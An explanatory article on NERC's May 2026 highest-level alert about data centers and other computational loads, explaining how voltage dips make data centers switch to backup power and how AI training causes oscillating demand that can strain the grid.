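# NERC's May 2026 highest-level alert on data centers and the power grid

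## What is NERC, and what does its highest-level alert mean?

On May 4, 2026, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability rules for the continent's high-voltage grid, issued an alert about data centers at the highest of its three alert levels. The alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), covers "computational loads", meaning electricity demand from servers, storage and networking equipment, whether used for AI training, cryptocurrency mining or ordinary data center work. NERC had seen the consumption of such loads drop by large amounts, or swing up and down, within seconds. This left operators little or no chance to respond, according to NERC's July progress report, *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026). NERC sent the alert to the companies that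 plan, own and operate the transmission network and told them they generally lacked adequate procedures for such customers.

The alert is about what happens to a grid when a very large customer changes its demand faster than anyone can react. This problem would exist even if there were enough power plants for everyone. Most public argument about data centers and electricity is about a separate problem, how much power they use. Utility Dive, a trade publication, reported NERC's forecast that summer peak demand will rise 24% in ten years, with data centers accounting for most of the increase.

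### How a grid stays in balance

A grid's wires store almost no energy, so power plants and batteries have to supply electricity at the moment customers use it. North American grids run on alternating current at 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz (Hz). This frequency comes from the rotation of the generators. A typical gas- or coal-fired generator spins 60 times a second, in step with all the others like it on the same interconnection (a regional grid that runs at a single frequency, such as the Eastern Interconnection or the Texas one). When demand exceeds supply, the generators lose some of their energy of motion and slow down. When a large customer suddenly disconnects, the turbines deliver more power than the remaining demand requires, and the generators speed up.

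Simple mechanics gives the pace. Let E be the kinetic energy in all the spinning machines and ΔP the surplus of power. The surplus goes into the machines, so E grows at the rate ΔP. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so the frequency f at first climbs at

df/dt = f × ΔP / (2E)

Suppose a grid holds 200,000 megawatt-seconds of kinetic energy and 1,500 megawatts (MW) of demand disappears. Frequency starts to rise at 60 × 1,500 / 400,000, or about 0.23 Hz per second. On a grid with five times the stored energy, the rate is about 0.05 Hz per second. These illustrative rates apply only for the first moments, because automatic controls soon begin to reduce the generators' output. Operators ordinarily hold the frequency within a few hundredths of a hertz of 60, and generators disconnect to avoid damage if it strays too far. The same loss is therefore more serious on a small interconnection,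 such as the one that covers most of Texas, than on the Eastern one.

Operators also watch voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current through a line. Unlike frequency, voltage varies from place to place. Engineers usually express it "per unit" (p.u.), as a fraction of its normal value, so 0.9 p.u. on a 230-kilovolt (kV) line means 207 kV. Heavy demand tends to pull the voltage down, and operators raise it with devices such as capacitor banks. If the demand then disappears while the capacitors stay on, the voltage overshoots.

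Most sudden disturbances start with a fault, such as a short circuit or a broken wire, often caused by lightning or a tree branch. During a short circuit, current surges into the fault and the voltage sags for some distance around it. Protective relays detect the abnormal current or voltage and signal circuit breakers at the ends of the line to open, which isolates the fault. On high-voltage lines this typically takes a few cycles, and five cycles last about 0.083 seconds. Engineers call a fault "normally cleared" when the protection works as designed and on time.

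Many faults on overhead lines are temporary because the arc goes out once the line loses power. Utilities therefore set breakers to reclose, or switch the line back on automatically, after a pause of a fraction of a second to many seconds. If a fallen branch still lies across the wires, the voltage sags again and the breakers reopen. Some breakers reclose several times before staying open, so a single branch can cause a series of voltage dips for nearby customers.

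These faults are routine, and planners have long designed the network on the assumption that a normally cleared fault will cause little loss of demand beyond the faulted line itself. That assumption no longer holds with data centers. Data Center Frontier's *Why NERC Now Sees AI Data Centers as Grid Actors* (2026) describes an earlier incident, investigated by NERC, in which a fault on a 230 kV line led to the loss of about 1,500 MW of demand, all of it from data centers. The data centers' own protection and controls dropped the load, not the utility's equipment. Frequency rose, and voltage reached 1.07 p.u. (about 246 kV on a 230 kV line) before operators lowered it by removing capacitor banks from service. NERC compared a loss of this size to a large nuclear plant suddenly coming online when its power wasn't needed.

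### Who runs the grid and who regulates it

Utilities founded NERC in 1968, three years after a blackout across the northeastern United States and Ontario. For decades its rules were voluntary. In August 2003, a larger blackout cut power to about 50 million people, which led Congress to add Section 215 to the Federal Power Act in 2005. The section provides for a single organization to write and enforce reliability rules, overseen by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity transmission in the US. FERC gave NERC that role in 2006.

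NERC drafts Reliability Standards and its board adopts them, but they aren't binding in the United States until FERC approves them. FERC can also reject a draft or order NERC to write a standard on a given subject. A company that breaks an approved standard can be fined more than a million dollars a day for each violation. NERC delegates much of the day-to-day monitoring to six regional organizations, including ReliabilityFirst, Texas RE and the Midwest Reliability Organization (MRO).

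NERC's standards apply to "registered entities", the companies on its registry. NERC groups these companies by what they do for the bulk power system, which includes the high-voltage network and the power plants that feed it, but not local distribution lines. Companies in six of these groups received the May 2026 alert.

| Class of registered entity | What it does |
|---|---|
| Transmission Owner | Owns and maintains lines and substations, and sets technical conditions for connecting to them |
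| Transmission Planner | Studies whether its part of the network will cope with future demand and with the loss of equipment |
| Planning Coordinator | Brings the plans for a wider area together |
| Transmission Operator | Runs the lines in real time, including switching and voltage control |
| Balancing Authority | Matches generation to demand in its area from moment to moment |
| Reliability Coordinator | Watches over a wide area and can direct the other operators in an emergency |

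One company often holds several of these roles. PJM, the grid operator for the Mid-Atlantic region, plans the network, balances supply and demand, and coordinates reliability, while utilities in its territory own the lines. NERC's documents use the easily confused abbreviations "TO" for an owner and "TOP" for an operator. Utility Dive assigned to operators several steps that NERC had assigned to owners, such as testing a new data center before it goes into service.

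### Alert levels and the earlier Level 3 alerts

An alert is much quicker to produce than a standard. NERC sends alerts under Rule 810 of its Rules of Procedure, and ReliabilityFirst's *NERC Alert* describes the three levels. Level 1, an Industry Advisory, is purely informational and requires no reply. Level 2, a Recommendation to Industry, proposes specific steps and requires a reply. Level 3, an Essential Action, also requires a reply and sets out steps that NERC considers essential to the reliability of the bulk power system. NERC's board of trustees must approve a Level 3 alert before it goes out.

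Legally, a Level 3 alert differs from a Level 2 alert only in requiring the board's approval and a formal judgment that the actions are essential. Both levels require recipients to reply.

NERC issued the Level 2 alert first, in September 2025, and decided from the responses that it needed the higher level. On April 7, 2026, NERC staff circulated a draft to an industry committee, trade groups and FERC, and asked for comments within a week. The alert was the first item on the agenda for an online board meeting on April 16, which was scheduled to last 45 minutes. In NERC's *Agenda Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026), staff proposed that the board approve the text "in substantially the form presented" and leave late changes to NERC's chief executive. Some changes were made. For example, the draft asked planners to study the stability of areas with computational loads at least once a year, but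 the published version doesn't specify an interval.

Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026), a legal blog post, describes the alert as only the third at Level 3 in NERC's 58-year history. A slide that NERC staff showed the board confirms the count. The 58-year span is a little misleading because it starts in 1968, whereas Rule 810 belongs to the system that followed the 2005 law, and all three alerts fall within three years.

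NERC issued its first highest-level alert in May 2023, on preparing for extreme cold. It listed eight actions for generator owners and several kinds of grid operator to take before the winter of 2023–2024. NERC issued the second, *Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling* (2025), on May 20, 2025. It covered solar farms, wind farms and batteries, which connect to the grid through power electronics. Many had cut their output unexpectedly when a fault occurred nearby. NERC had analyzed major events since 2016 that added up to more than 15,000 MW of lost generation, and planning studies had predicted none of them.

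The 2025 alert is a close precedent. It concerns much the same failure on the supply side, where electronic equipment reacts to a brief disturbance in ways that planners' models do not include. It also shows how slowly softer measures can work. NERC issued four Level 2 alerts on the subject before it went to Level 3. Along the way, it found that generator owners were not implementing its voluntary recommendations and that many did not have the requested data about their own plants readily available. With computational loads, NERC moved from Level 2 to Level 3 in about eight months. In a March 2026 letter to FERC, reproduced by Data Center Frontier, NERC chief executive James Robb cited the lessons of solar, wind and batteries and said NERC was now working on many tasks in parallel that it would normally take in sequence.

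### What the alert obliged its recipients to do

Under Rule 810, recipients had to acknowledge the alert by midnight Eastern time on May 11, 2026, and report on the status of their activities by midnight on August 3, even if they had done nothing. The August responses were mandatory and concerned a final document rather than a proposal, although Climate Solutions Law calls them "comments".

The seven Essential Actions range from collecting better data about computational loads to setting up direct lines of communication with them. NERC wrote in the instructions that companies "should consider" these actions, but that the alert "does not create a mandatory obligation to take the Essential Actions" and no organization would face penalties for failing to implement them. NERC also noted that the actions may be of little use to a company that has no computational loads and expects none within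 two years, but that a company that could feasibly receive a request to connect one should act before the request arrives.

The questionnaire also suggests that the actions are not binding, because it let companies answer that they had no plans to adopt them. It has 33 questions, but no company had to answer them all. Nine went to everyone, and the rest depended on a company's role. A company registered only as a Transmission Owner had 18 questions to answer, and one registered only as a Balancing Authority had 12. For each action, NERC asked whether the company's current practice already included it. Companies could answer yes, "No, however, we plan to modify our requirements to include" it, or "No, and we have no plans to modify our requirements". Those that chose the second answer could give a date as late as "Beyond 2028", and those that chose the third only had to explain why in a text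 box.

The alert does not excuse a breach of any standard already in force. Several of its actions build on existing standards, including TPL-001, which sets out how the transmission network must perform in planning studies when equipment fails. A planner could not be fined for ignoring the alert, but if the same neglect also broke TPL-001, the usual penalties would apply.

Many descriptions of the alert are stronger than this. Utility Dive wrote of "required actions" and of companies that "must act", and a Robert Walton headline listed in its *Trendline on Reliability* described NERC as mandating action. NERC used the same language in its May statement to reporters and its July update, which both refer to seven actions that registered entities "must implement". The July update also describes a separate guideline on large loads, published three days before the alert, as non-binding, but does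 not describe the alert that way. Organizations close to NERC used similar language. Mitchell (2026), in *NERC to Host FAQ Webinar on Level 3 Computational Load Alert Requirements*, wrote for MRO that the alert requires companies to implement the actions. *Recent NERC Action on Large Load Report* (2026), from New York State's reliability council (NYSRC), says Level 3 alerts require companies to take certain actions and report on them.

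These accounts are mistaken about the law. The alert's own instructions make explicit that it does not oblige companies to change how they plan or run their networks. Under the law, such an obligation comes from a standard that FERC has approved, and FERC approved nothing here. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers From Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reaches the same conclusion, despite the word "obligations" in its title. NERC's "must" is best read as expressing engineering urgency. NERC worded its 2025 alert more carefully, writing that it would "require" companies to acknowledge and respond, and would "urge" them to take the actions.

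Data Center Frontier at one point calls the actions "voluntary guidelines", which is accurate in that there are no penalties for not taking them, but it understates the reporting involved. NERC planned to compile companies' answers, send FERC a report within 30 days of the August deadline, and use the answers in drafting later standards. This puts only modest pressure on any single company, because the report is anonymized and FERC would learn how many companies were lagging but not which ones. But a company that had told NERC it had "no plans" would be in a bad position if a data center on its lines then caused an outage.

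### Why the alert did not go to data centers

NERC could not send a Level 3 alert to data centers, whose equipment causes the problem, or require them to reply. They were not registered entities in May 2026 because NERC's registry had no class for large consumers of this kind. Texas RE pointed out that only companies registered in the six classes could view and answer the alert in NERC's system, although anyone could read the public copy.

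Grid companies therefore had to work through their customers. A Transmission Owner can require data and testing as a condition of connecting to its lines, which gives it leverage over a data center that has yet to connect but probably less over one that has been running for years. For changes inside the customer's facility, NERC asked only that Transmission Owners coordinate with data centers "where possible". It evidently expected difficulty, since it asked whether the actions would require coordination with an outside commercial company or action by another regulator. Andrew Webber, whose company Digital Power Optimization builds and manages data centers, told Utility Dive that the wider effort to align the two industries would take years, and he doubted that NERC would easily win "genuine buy-in" from the data center industry.

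To try to close the gap, NERC had already proposed a new class, the Computational Load Entity, on April 1, 2026. It covered sites of 20 MW or more, connected at 60 kV or above, with at least about 1 MW of computing equipment. The draft standards that followed raised the size and voltage thresholds to 50 MW and 100 kV, according to Walton's October article, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (2026). NERC submitted its proposals to FERC in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026).

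## Why do data centers drop off the grid when a distant line fails?

When a high-voltage line short-circuits, the voltage sags at data centers miles away, and their protective equipment switches them to batteries or diesel generators even though the lines that feed them are intact. Engineers call this a load transfer. The computers keep running, but the grid loses their demand within a fraction of a second.

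### From a voltage dip to backup power

The voltage dips are deep but very short. In the July 2024 incident in Northern Virginia, they lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds and cut the local voltage to 25–40% of normal, according to NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. A dip like that makes lamps flicker, but it may crash a server, because the server's internal power supply stores only enough energy for about 10 to 20 milliseconds at full load.

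Data center designers work from the ITIC curve, named after the Information Technology Industry Council. The curve gives the voltage dips that computing equipment should tolerate, such as a complete loss of voltage for 20 milliseconds or a fall to 0.7 p.u. for half a second. A dip to 0.3 p.u. for 50 milliseconds is outside those limits, so an owner can't count on the servers to survive it unaided. The servers need protective equipment between them and the grid, and that equipment largely determines how the data center's demand on the grid changes during a dip. Designers of the protective equipment typically follow the ITIC curve too, according to webinar slides from CIGRE USNC (2025), the US committee of an international association of grid engineers.

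The equipment is an uninterruptible power supply (UPS). In the usual design, a rectifier converts the grid's alternating current to direct current, an inverter converts it back for the servers, and a battery is connected between them. When the incoming voltage leaves the permitted range, the rectifier stops drawing power and the battery takes over without interruption. Some operators save energy by running the UPS in an "eco" mode, in which grid power bypasses the converters and an electronic switch has to bring in the battery within milliseconds. In either mode, once the battery takes over, the servers draw almost no power from the grid.

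How long it stays there depends on the design. NERC describes three.

| Backup design | What carries the servers | How their demand returns to the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Central battery UPS, typically 2–5 MW each | A battery, until the voltage recovers or a generator starts | Automatically, soon after the voltage recovers |
| Rack-level battery UPS, typically 3–4 kW each | The same, for one rack of servers at a time | Automatically, soon after the voltage recovers |
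| Diesel rotary UPS | A spinning flywheel that drives a generator while a diesel engine starts | Usually by hand |

Battery systems can return a data center's load to the grid in a fraction of a second or take more than ten seconds. Slides in NERC's *LLWG Tech Conference Presentations* (2026), from a meeting of its working group on large loads, give the settings of one UPS design. When the voltage dips to between 0.15 and 0.5 p.u., the unit puts the servers on battery but stays ready to return quickly if the voltage recovers within 1.5 seconds. Below 0.15 p.u., the limit is 250 milliseconds. After a longer dip, the unit commits fully to its battery, waits for one second of stable grid voltage and then, by default, takes ten seconds to ramp its demand back up. The slides call this slower sequence the traditional behavior.

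With settings like these, each of the 2024 dips would have caused only a momentary loss of demand. But many sites also have a control scheme that counts dips. NERC found that after three dips within one minute, such a scheme typically switches the site to backup power and keeps it there until staff reconnect it by hand. A dip usually counts if the voltage falls below about 0.7 to 0.8 p.u., according to *Mitigating Data Center Impact on Grid Stability* (Talukdar, Marti and colleagues, 2026).

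Reclosing can push a counter of this kind to its limit, because it can turn one fault into several dips. In 2024, the second dip came half a second after the first, and the third came 16 seconds after the first. The counters reached their limit well within the minute, and most of the load that stayed off the grid disconnected at the third dip. The utility's breakers and the data centers' controls both worked as intended.

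It makes sense for owners to count dips because repeated transfers drain the battery, which can supply the servers for a few minutes at most while a generator starts. If the grid keeps faltering, the battery could be empty when a longer outage comes. Three dips in a minute are a reasonable sign of trouble on the line, but a routine reclosing sequence can also produce them.

A cooling failure can take a site off the grid even when the servers' own power supply would have returned. Chillers, pumps and fans run on motors that often have no UPS. In a deep voltage dip, the magnetic switches that hold a motor's circuit closed can open within a cycle or two, and the electronic drives that control motor speed can shut down if the voltage falls below their limits. A large chiller may then need minutes to restart, while a hall full of busy servers heats up. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group,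 told NERC that cooling is critical after a disturbance (Bauer, *Data Center Event*, 2025). Shamseldein, Gao and colleagues (2026) write in *Reliability Impacts of Large Loads*, a report for the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG), a nonprofit association of power engineers, that such failures can cut a site's demand several seconds after the dip, when the rest of the grid has already begun to recover.

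### Why neighboring sites leave together

The 1,500 MW of demand that dropped off the grid in 2024 came from about 60 points at 25 to 30 substations. The losses at each point ranged from 2 to 85 MW, by Bauer's count. Any one of them would have been minor for a grid that routinely copes with the loss of a 1,000 MW power plant.

Conventional demand rarely drops together like this. Homes, shops and factories contain many kinds of equipment with different tolerances, spread over a wide area, so a dip disconnects only a little of it in each place. Data centers cluster together, and many follow the same ITIC curve and use similar UPS equipment with similar settings. Shalin Savalia, an engineer at Amazon Web Services who designs data center power systems, writes in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that the industry also copied standard designs from campus to campus. When a dip reaches these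 similar sites at the same moment, they respond in the same way.

Data center owners set their equipment to transfer to battery early, which makes sense for each of them individually. Savalia points out that a transfer costs the owner almost nothing, while a power loss to a rack of servers can be very expensive. Any harm from the transfer falls on the grid and its other users, and it depends on how many neighbors transfer too, which the owner can neither see nor control. ESIG's *Large Load Disturbance Events* compares this with the 2003 blackout, when protection settings that were sensible for individual power plants caused many of them to disconnect at the same time.

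Accounts differ on what is wrong with the settings. Emanuel Bernabeu, chair of PJM's Operating Committee, said after the larger loss of July 2026 that data centers were too sensitive to voltage and disconnected too early. Savalia argues that in 2024 nobody had coordinated two protection schemes, the utility's reclosing and the customers' counters, and that sensitivity was not the main fault.

The evidence from 2024 favors Savalia's explanation. Most of the lasting loss came at the third dip, and a less sensitive counter would have prevented much of it even if every UPS had still switched briefly to battery. Changing the counter can also be cheaper than changing the equipment's tolerance for low voltage. Utilities can act too, and NERC advised them to consider the possible loss of data centers when they configure automatic reclosing, although fewer reclosing attempts would leave some lines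 out of service after a fault that had already cleared on its own.

Locking out after three dips is a design choice, and Talukdar and colleagues tested an alternative. They recreated a series of dips like those of 2024 on a real-time simulator connected to physical controllers. Their simulated data center had a large battery and software that assessed each dip by its depth, duration and recovery. It stayed connected throughout, and its demand returned to the previous level within 100 milliseconds of the voltage recovering. Four of the seven researchers work for Verrus, which sells the design. The test also involved a new site with a large battery, so it gives little indication of how cheaply an existing site could do the same.

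### What the loss does to frequency

A brief cut in demand during a voltage dip does no harm and can even help, as Shamseldein and colleagues note, because it eases the strain on the network. It becomes a problem when demand stays low after the voltage recovers, because the surplus power then raises the frequency.

The formula in the previous section gave the speed of the rise in the first moments. Its eventual size depends on how strongly generators and the remaining customers react. As the frequency climbs, automatic governors reduce the turbines' output, and motors across the grid spin slightly faster and draw more power. NERC's *M-4 Interconnection Frequency Response* measures the combined effect in megawatts per 0.1 Hz, which leads to a simple estimate:

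change in frequency = lost load / frequency response

For the Eastern Interconnection, NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025) gives a median response of 2,321 MW per 0.1 Hz across 44 events in the 2024 operating year. A loss of 1,500 MW should therefore raise the frequency by

1,500 / 2,321 × 0.1 Hz ≈ 0.065 Hz

At the mean response of 2,673 MW per 0.1 Hz, the frequency would rise by 0.056 Hz. The response varies with the time and the mix of plants running, and the rise would be 0.12 Hz at the weakest response among the 44 events and 0.02 Hz at the strongest. In Texas, where the median response was 1,440 MW per 0.1 Hz, the same loss would raise the frequency by about 0.10 Hz.

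In July 2024 the frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz, a little below the estimate. The gap was wider in July 2026, when about 3,800 MW left the grid. The median and mean figures imply a rise of 0.16 or 0.14 Hz, but the peak was 60.092 Hz, according to *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, a presentation for PJM (Wharton, 2026). One reason may be that the load left in stages, so generators were already reducing their output when the last of it disconnected. Another may be that NERC calculates its figure from events in which the frequency fell, mostly after the loss of a power plant. A plant already at full output can't produce more during a shortage, but it can produce less during a surplus. The formula therefore probably overestimates the frequency rise when load is lost, at least while most plants are running well above their minimum output.

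Shamseldein and colleagues warn that if the rise is large enough to make generators disconnect, the surplus could turn into a shortage and start a cascade. Neither incident came close to that.

Losing this demand can also destabilize generators near the fault. During a short circuit, these generators can't deliver their full output, so they speed up relative to machines elsewhere. Once the breakers clear the fault, nearby demand absorbs power and helps slow them again. If that demand has disconnected, the generators swing more widely and are more likely to fall out of step with the rest of the grid.

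### Why voltage overshoots and more sites leave

The frequency rises by nearly the same amount from Florida to Ontario, but the voltage rises mostly near the data centers because it depends on the local balance of reactive power. Reactive power, measured in megavars (Mvar), is energy that flows back and forth between sources and the magnetic and electric fields of equipment in every cycle without doing lasting work. A local shortage of it lowers the voltage, and a surplus raises it.

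Heavily loaded lines and transformers absorb a lot of reactive power, roughly in proportion to the square of the current. Capacitor banks supply it. If a cluster of data centers leaves and the current in a line halves, the line absorbs only a quarter as much, and much of the banks' output becomes surplus. The effect on voltage is approximately

change in voltage (p.u.) = surplus reactive power / short-circuit strength

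Short-circuit strength is a measure of how firmly the grid holds the voltage at a given place. To find it, engineers multiply the normal voltage by the current that would flow into a short circuit there and by √3, because the grid has three phases. As an illustration, take a 230 kV substation where that current would be 30,000 amperes, close to the 28,800 that Dominion, the local utility, measured in the July 2026 fault. Its short-circuit strength is

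√3 × 230 kV × 30 kA ≈ 12,000 megavolt-amperes (MVA)

Suppose the data centers and the lines feeding them had been absorbing 600 Mvar, all from capacitor banks. If the demand disappears and the banks stay on, the voltage rises by 600 / 12,000 = 0.05 p.u., or 11.5 kV. A substation running at 1.02 p.u. would go to 1.07 p.u. The rise would be twice as large in a part of the grid half as strong.

This rough calculation treats a whole district as one point and leaves out two effects, one that increases the surplus and one that reduces it. A capacitor bank's output grows with the square of the voltage, so a 5% rise makes the surplus about 10% larger. Generators with automatic voltage regulators absorb part of the surplus. In the July 2026 event, one generator close to the data centers absorbed 266 Mvar and one farther away absorbed 150 Mvar, according to Dominion engineers who presented alongside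 Wharton.

High voltage can then cause more data centers to disconnect. When the initial dip makes some sites transfer to backup power, the load on the lines falls and the voltage rises for the sites still on the grid. A UPS also has an upper voltage limit, because sustained overvoltage damages equipment. The ITIC curve allows no more than 1.1 p.u. for long, and owners can set a tighter limit. If the voltage exceeds the limit at some of the remaining sites, they transfer too, which reduces the load further and raises the voltage again.

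PJM reported that this happened in July 2026, when high voltage from a first loss of 2,970 MW led to a second of 1,099 MW. High voltage may not fully explain the second loss, because Dominion's timeline shows that breakers switched the faulted line back on twice in the 15 seconds before it. With the additional voltage dips, some sites could have reached the number of dips that triggers a disconnection.

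Such a chain dies out if each megawatt of lost load causes less than one more megawatt to disconnect. The two losses of July 2026 suggest a ratio of about 0.37 at most. The chain then stopped, partly because protective relays switched off capacitor banks when the voltage got too high and operators lowered it further. The ratio would be higher where the grid is weaker or where more sites have upper limits close to the normal voltage. NERC's *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026), a guideline published three days before the alert, warns that high voltage and high frequency together could trip protective relays and lead to a cascading outage.

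### Why the return is a risk too

Whether reconnecting the load helps the grid depends on when it happens. If a data center resumes its normal demand within a second or so of the dip, governors have hardly moved and the old balance returns. Ten minutes later, power plants have reduced their output to match the smaller demand. If 1,500 MW then returns at once, the grid is 1,500 MW short, and the same formula gives a frequency drop of about 0.065 Hz.

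Although gradual for one building, the default ten-second ramp described above can raise a region's demand abruptly if many UPS units start it at once. If units serving 1,500 MW did so, demand would grow by 150 MW per second, or 9,000 MW per minute. A large gas-fired plant typically changes its output by tens of megawatts per minute. Shamseldein and colleagues warn that a severe enough fall in frequency could trigger automatic load shedding, in which relays cut off other customers to protect the rest of the grid.

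When the load returns, its current pulls the voltage down. By then, operators may have switched off the capacitor banks that support voltage and switched on reactors, which absorb reactive power. The voltage could conceivably fall far enough to send some sites back to their batteries, though this has not appeared in the Virginia incidents.

Because data centers have so far been reconnected by hand, their load has returned to the grid gradually, more by accident than by plan. NERC saw no significant problem with reconnection in 2024, when much of the load stayed off the grid for hours, but it advised operators to limit the speed of reconnection in their agreements with large customers. *Large Load Risk* (Henry, 2026), an article by the chief engineer of Texas RE, likewise treats a managed return as part of good performance, along with ride-through, the ability to stay connected through the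 disturbance.

### Why planning studies missed it

When NERC's board approved the May 2026 alert, it noted that planning studies had not predicted the many losses of computational load that NERC had analyzed since 2022. The minutes are in NERC's *Open Board of Trustees Mid Year Meeting Materials* (2026). Much of the explanation lies in how planners represent demand. A traditional model makes a customer's power draw P depend only on the voltage V at that moment:

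P = P₀ × (V / V₀)ⁿ

Here P₀ and V₀ are the normal power and voltage, and n depends on the type of equipment. For a simple heater, n is 2. If the voltage falls to 0.3 p.u., the model cuts the heater's demand to 9% of normal. When the voltage returns to 1.0, demand returns to 100%, because demand in this equation depends only on the present voltage. The model doesn't include batteries, counters or staff who must reconnect the site by hand, so it can't show a loss of demand that lasts after the voltage recovers, whichever line fails.

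More detailed simulations include motors that stall or trip, but modeling a counter also requires a record of earlier voltage dips. A typical stability study simulates one fault and the seconds after it, whereas the breakers in July 2024 produced six dips over 82 seconds. Planners had also worried for decades about the opposite event, the sudden loss of a large power plant. They assumed that most demand would stay connected after a fault, which was reasonable when demand came from thousands of small, varied customers.

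The newer models represent the transfer itself. In the May alert, NERC recommended using, at a minimum, a model called PERC1 ("Power Electronic Reconnecting and Ceasing"), in which load can stop drawing power after a dip and later return. The model needs the site's actual trip and reconnection settings, and the customer may be the only one who knows them. These settings can also go out of date. For example, experts in Texas told NERC that some projects had changed from data centers to cryptocurrency mines after winning approval to connect.

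When planners don't know a data center's trip settings, they can assume the worst. ERCOT's *Large Load Stability Studies Whitepaper* (2025), from the grid operator for most of Texas, tells them to model electronic loads with conservative trip settings unless there is good evidence that the sites will ride through. According to Savalia in Power Magazine, the default assumption is that a load trips whenever the voltage stays below 0.75 p.u. for 20 milliseconds, then stays off for the rest of the simulation. Every dip in the 2024 incident was deep and long enough to meet that test, so the assumption would have revealed the danger in advance. It would also overstate the loss wherever equipment reconnects promptly, which gives owners with better equipment a reason to share their settings.

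## How can AI training disturb the grid without disconnecting?

While a site trains an AI model, its demand can rise and fall by tens of megawatts every few seconds, even when every line and generator around it is working normally. NERC cited both "significant oscillations" and sudden losses of load as reasons for its May 2026 alert. Engineers have measured the swings in demand directly, but they are less certain how far the swings endanger the wider grid, because most of the evidence for that danger comes from simulations and from oscillations with other causes.

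### Why thousands of chips swing in step

Training repeats one step many thousands of times. In each step, every GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of chip that does most AI work) processes its share of a batch of data and calculates how the model should change. The GPUs then combine their results over the network, so that they all begin the next step with the same model. No GPU can start that step until the exchange is complete, so the slowest one limits the speed of the whole run, as *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) points out.

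A GPU draws close to its rated power while computing and can drop close to idle power during the exchange, according to *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and the chip maker NVIDIA. Power also dips when the GPUs save a checkpoint, a copy of the model from which training can resume after a failure. Programmers can overlap some of the exchange with computing, but most jobs still pause noticeably at the end of each step.

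In an ordinary data center, the servers do unrelated work, so changes in their power use largely cancel out. If 10,000 servers each vary by 1 kW independently, their total typically varies by about 100 kW, because independent variations add up as the square root of their number. If the servers all rise and fall together, the total varies by 10 MW.

Inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests, runs on similar chips, but their power demand doesn't rise and fall together because requests arrive at different times and are handled independently. NERC found no such rapid ramps in current inference, according to its July 2025 white paper *Characteristics and Risks of Emerging Large Loads*, attached to *Corrected Surrebuttal Testimony of Claire M. Eubanks, P.E.* (2025) in a Missouri case on rates for large customers. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause*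 (2026) draws the same distinction. Cryptocurrency machines also work independently, and a mine's demand is usually steady, though it can change quickly when electricity prices rise or a grid operator gives an order. One mine recorded in NERC's white paper cut its demand by 298 MW in 25 seconds, in a single ramp rather than a repeating swing.

### How large and how fast the swings are

The same white paper includes a high-speed recording from a 50 MW block of a 200 MW training data center. Demand changed fastest as a training run began, at 1.9 p.u. per second for about a quarter of a second. If 1 p.u. means the block's full 50 MW, demand changed by about 24 MW in that time. Demand at xAI's Colossus in Memphis, then the largest training cluster, could change by 35–70 MW or more within a minute as training started and stopped.

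Choukse and colleagues analyzed the power drawn by racks of NVIDIA H100 chips during a large training job and found the strongest swings between 0.2 and 3 Hz, or one cycle every 0.3 to 5 seconds. They write that the total power draw of a single data center can swing by tens of megawatts, and that the size of the swing is proportional to the number of GPUs in the job. Sites have since become much larger. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) puts AI training campuses at 300 MW to 10,000 MW, with some of the 2,000 MW sites already partly running.

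The GPUs are not perfectly synchronized. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes power measurements at a 150 MW Meta data center with 83,000 NVIDIA GB200 chips, where different chips and racks peaked milliseconds apart. These timing differences smooth the most abrupt changes in total power but have little effect on a swing that lasts seconds.

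Power plants can't follow demand at this speed. NVIDIA says that generators can take one to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden ramp. A large interconnection has enough energy in its batteries and spinning machines to cover a single swing of this size, so the danger comes mainly from repeated swings.

### Why the rhythm matters

Generators on a grid behave a little like weights joined by springs. After a disturbance, those in one region speed up and slow down relative to those in another, at a natural frequency that depends on the machines and the lines between them. This oscillation normally dies away because some equipment removes energy from the motion, which is called damping. But if something outside keeps pushing, it causes a forced oscillation, which lasts as long as the pushing does. Resonance occurs when the pushes arrive at a natural frequency. Each push then adds to the effect of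 the last, and the oscillation grows until damping removes energy as fast as the pushes supply it.

Choukse and colleagues give three ranges of natural frequency. The last column compares them with the rhythm of training.

| Natural frequency | What swings | How training could excite it |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 1 Hz | Generators in one region against those in another | Directly, with steps of one second or longer |
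| About 1–2.5 Hz | Generators in the same plant or in neighboring plants | Directly, with steps of 0.4 to 1 second |
| About 7 Hz to over 100 Hz | Parts of a turbine-generator shaft, twisting against each other | Mainly through the abrupt edges of each swing |

Suppose a training site's demand alternates between 200 MW and 100 MW, with two seconds at each level. Its period is four seconds and its frequency 0.25 Hz, which is also roughly a natural frequency of the Eastern Interconnection. A square wave like this consists of a main component at 0.25 Hz and smaller ones at odd multiples of that frequency. The main component rises and falls around the average of 150 MW by

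(2 / π) × 100 MW ≈ 64 MW

For a simple oscillator, the amplification is

gain = 1 / √((1 − r²)² + (2ζr)²)

where r is the frequency of the pushes divided by the natural frequency, and ζ (zeta) is the damping ratio. The gain compares the oscillation with the response to an equally strong push applied very slowly. With an illustrative damping ratio of 0.05, the gain is 10 when the two frequencies match. If each training step took five seconds instead of four, it would be only 2.7, and with a two-second step it would be 0.33. At resonance the oscillation would reach 95% of its full size in about 38 seconds, so a training run that lasts weeks gives it ample time to build up.

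Only part of a site's push goes into any one natural oscillation, so a gain of 10 doesn't mean that 64 MW becomes 640 MW on a distant line. The effect depends heavily on the site's location. NERC's white paper notes that sites near the edge of an interconnection generally excite the region-to-region oscillations more easily than sites near its center.

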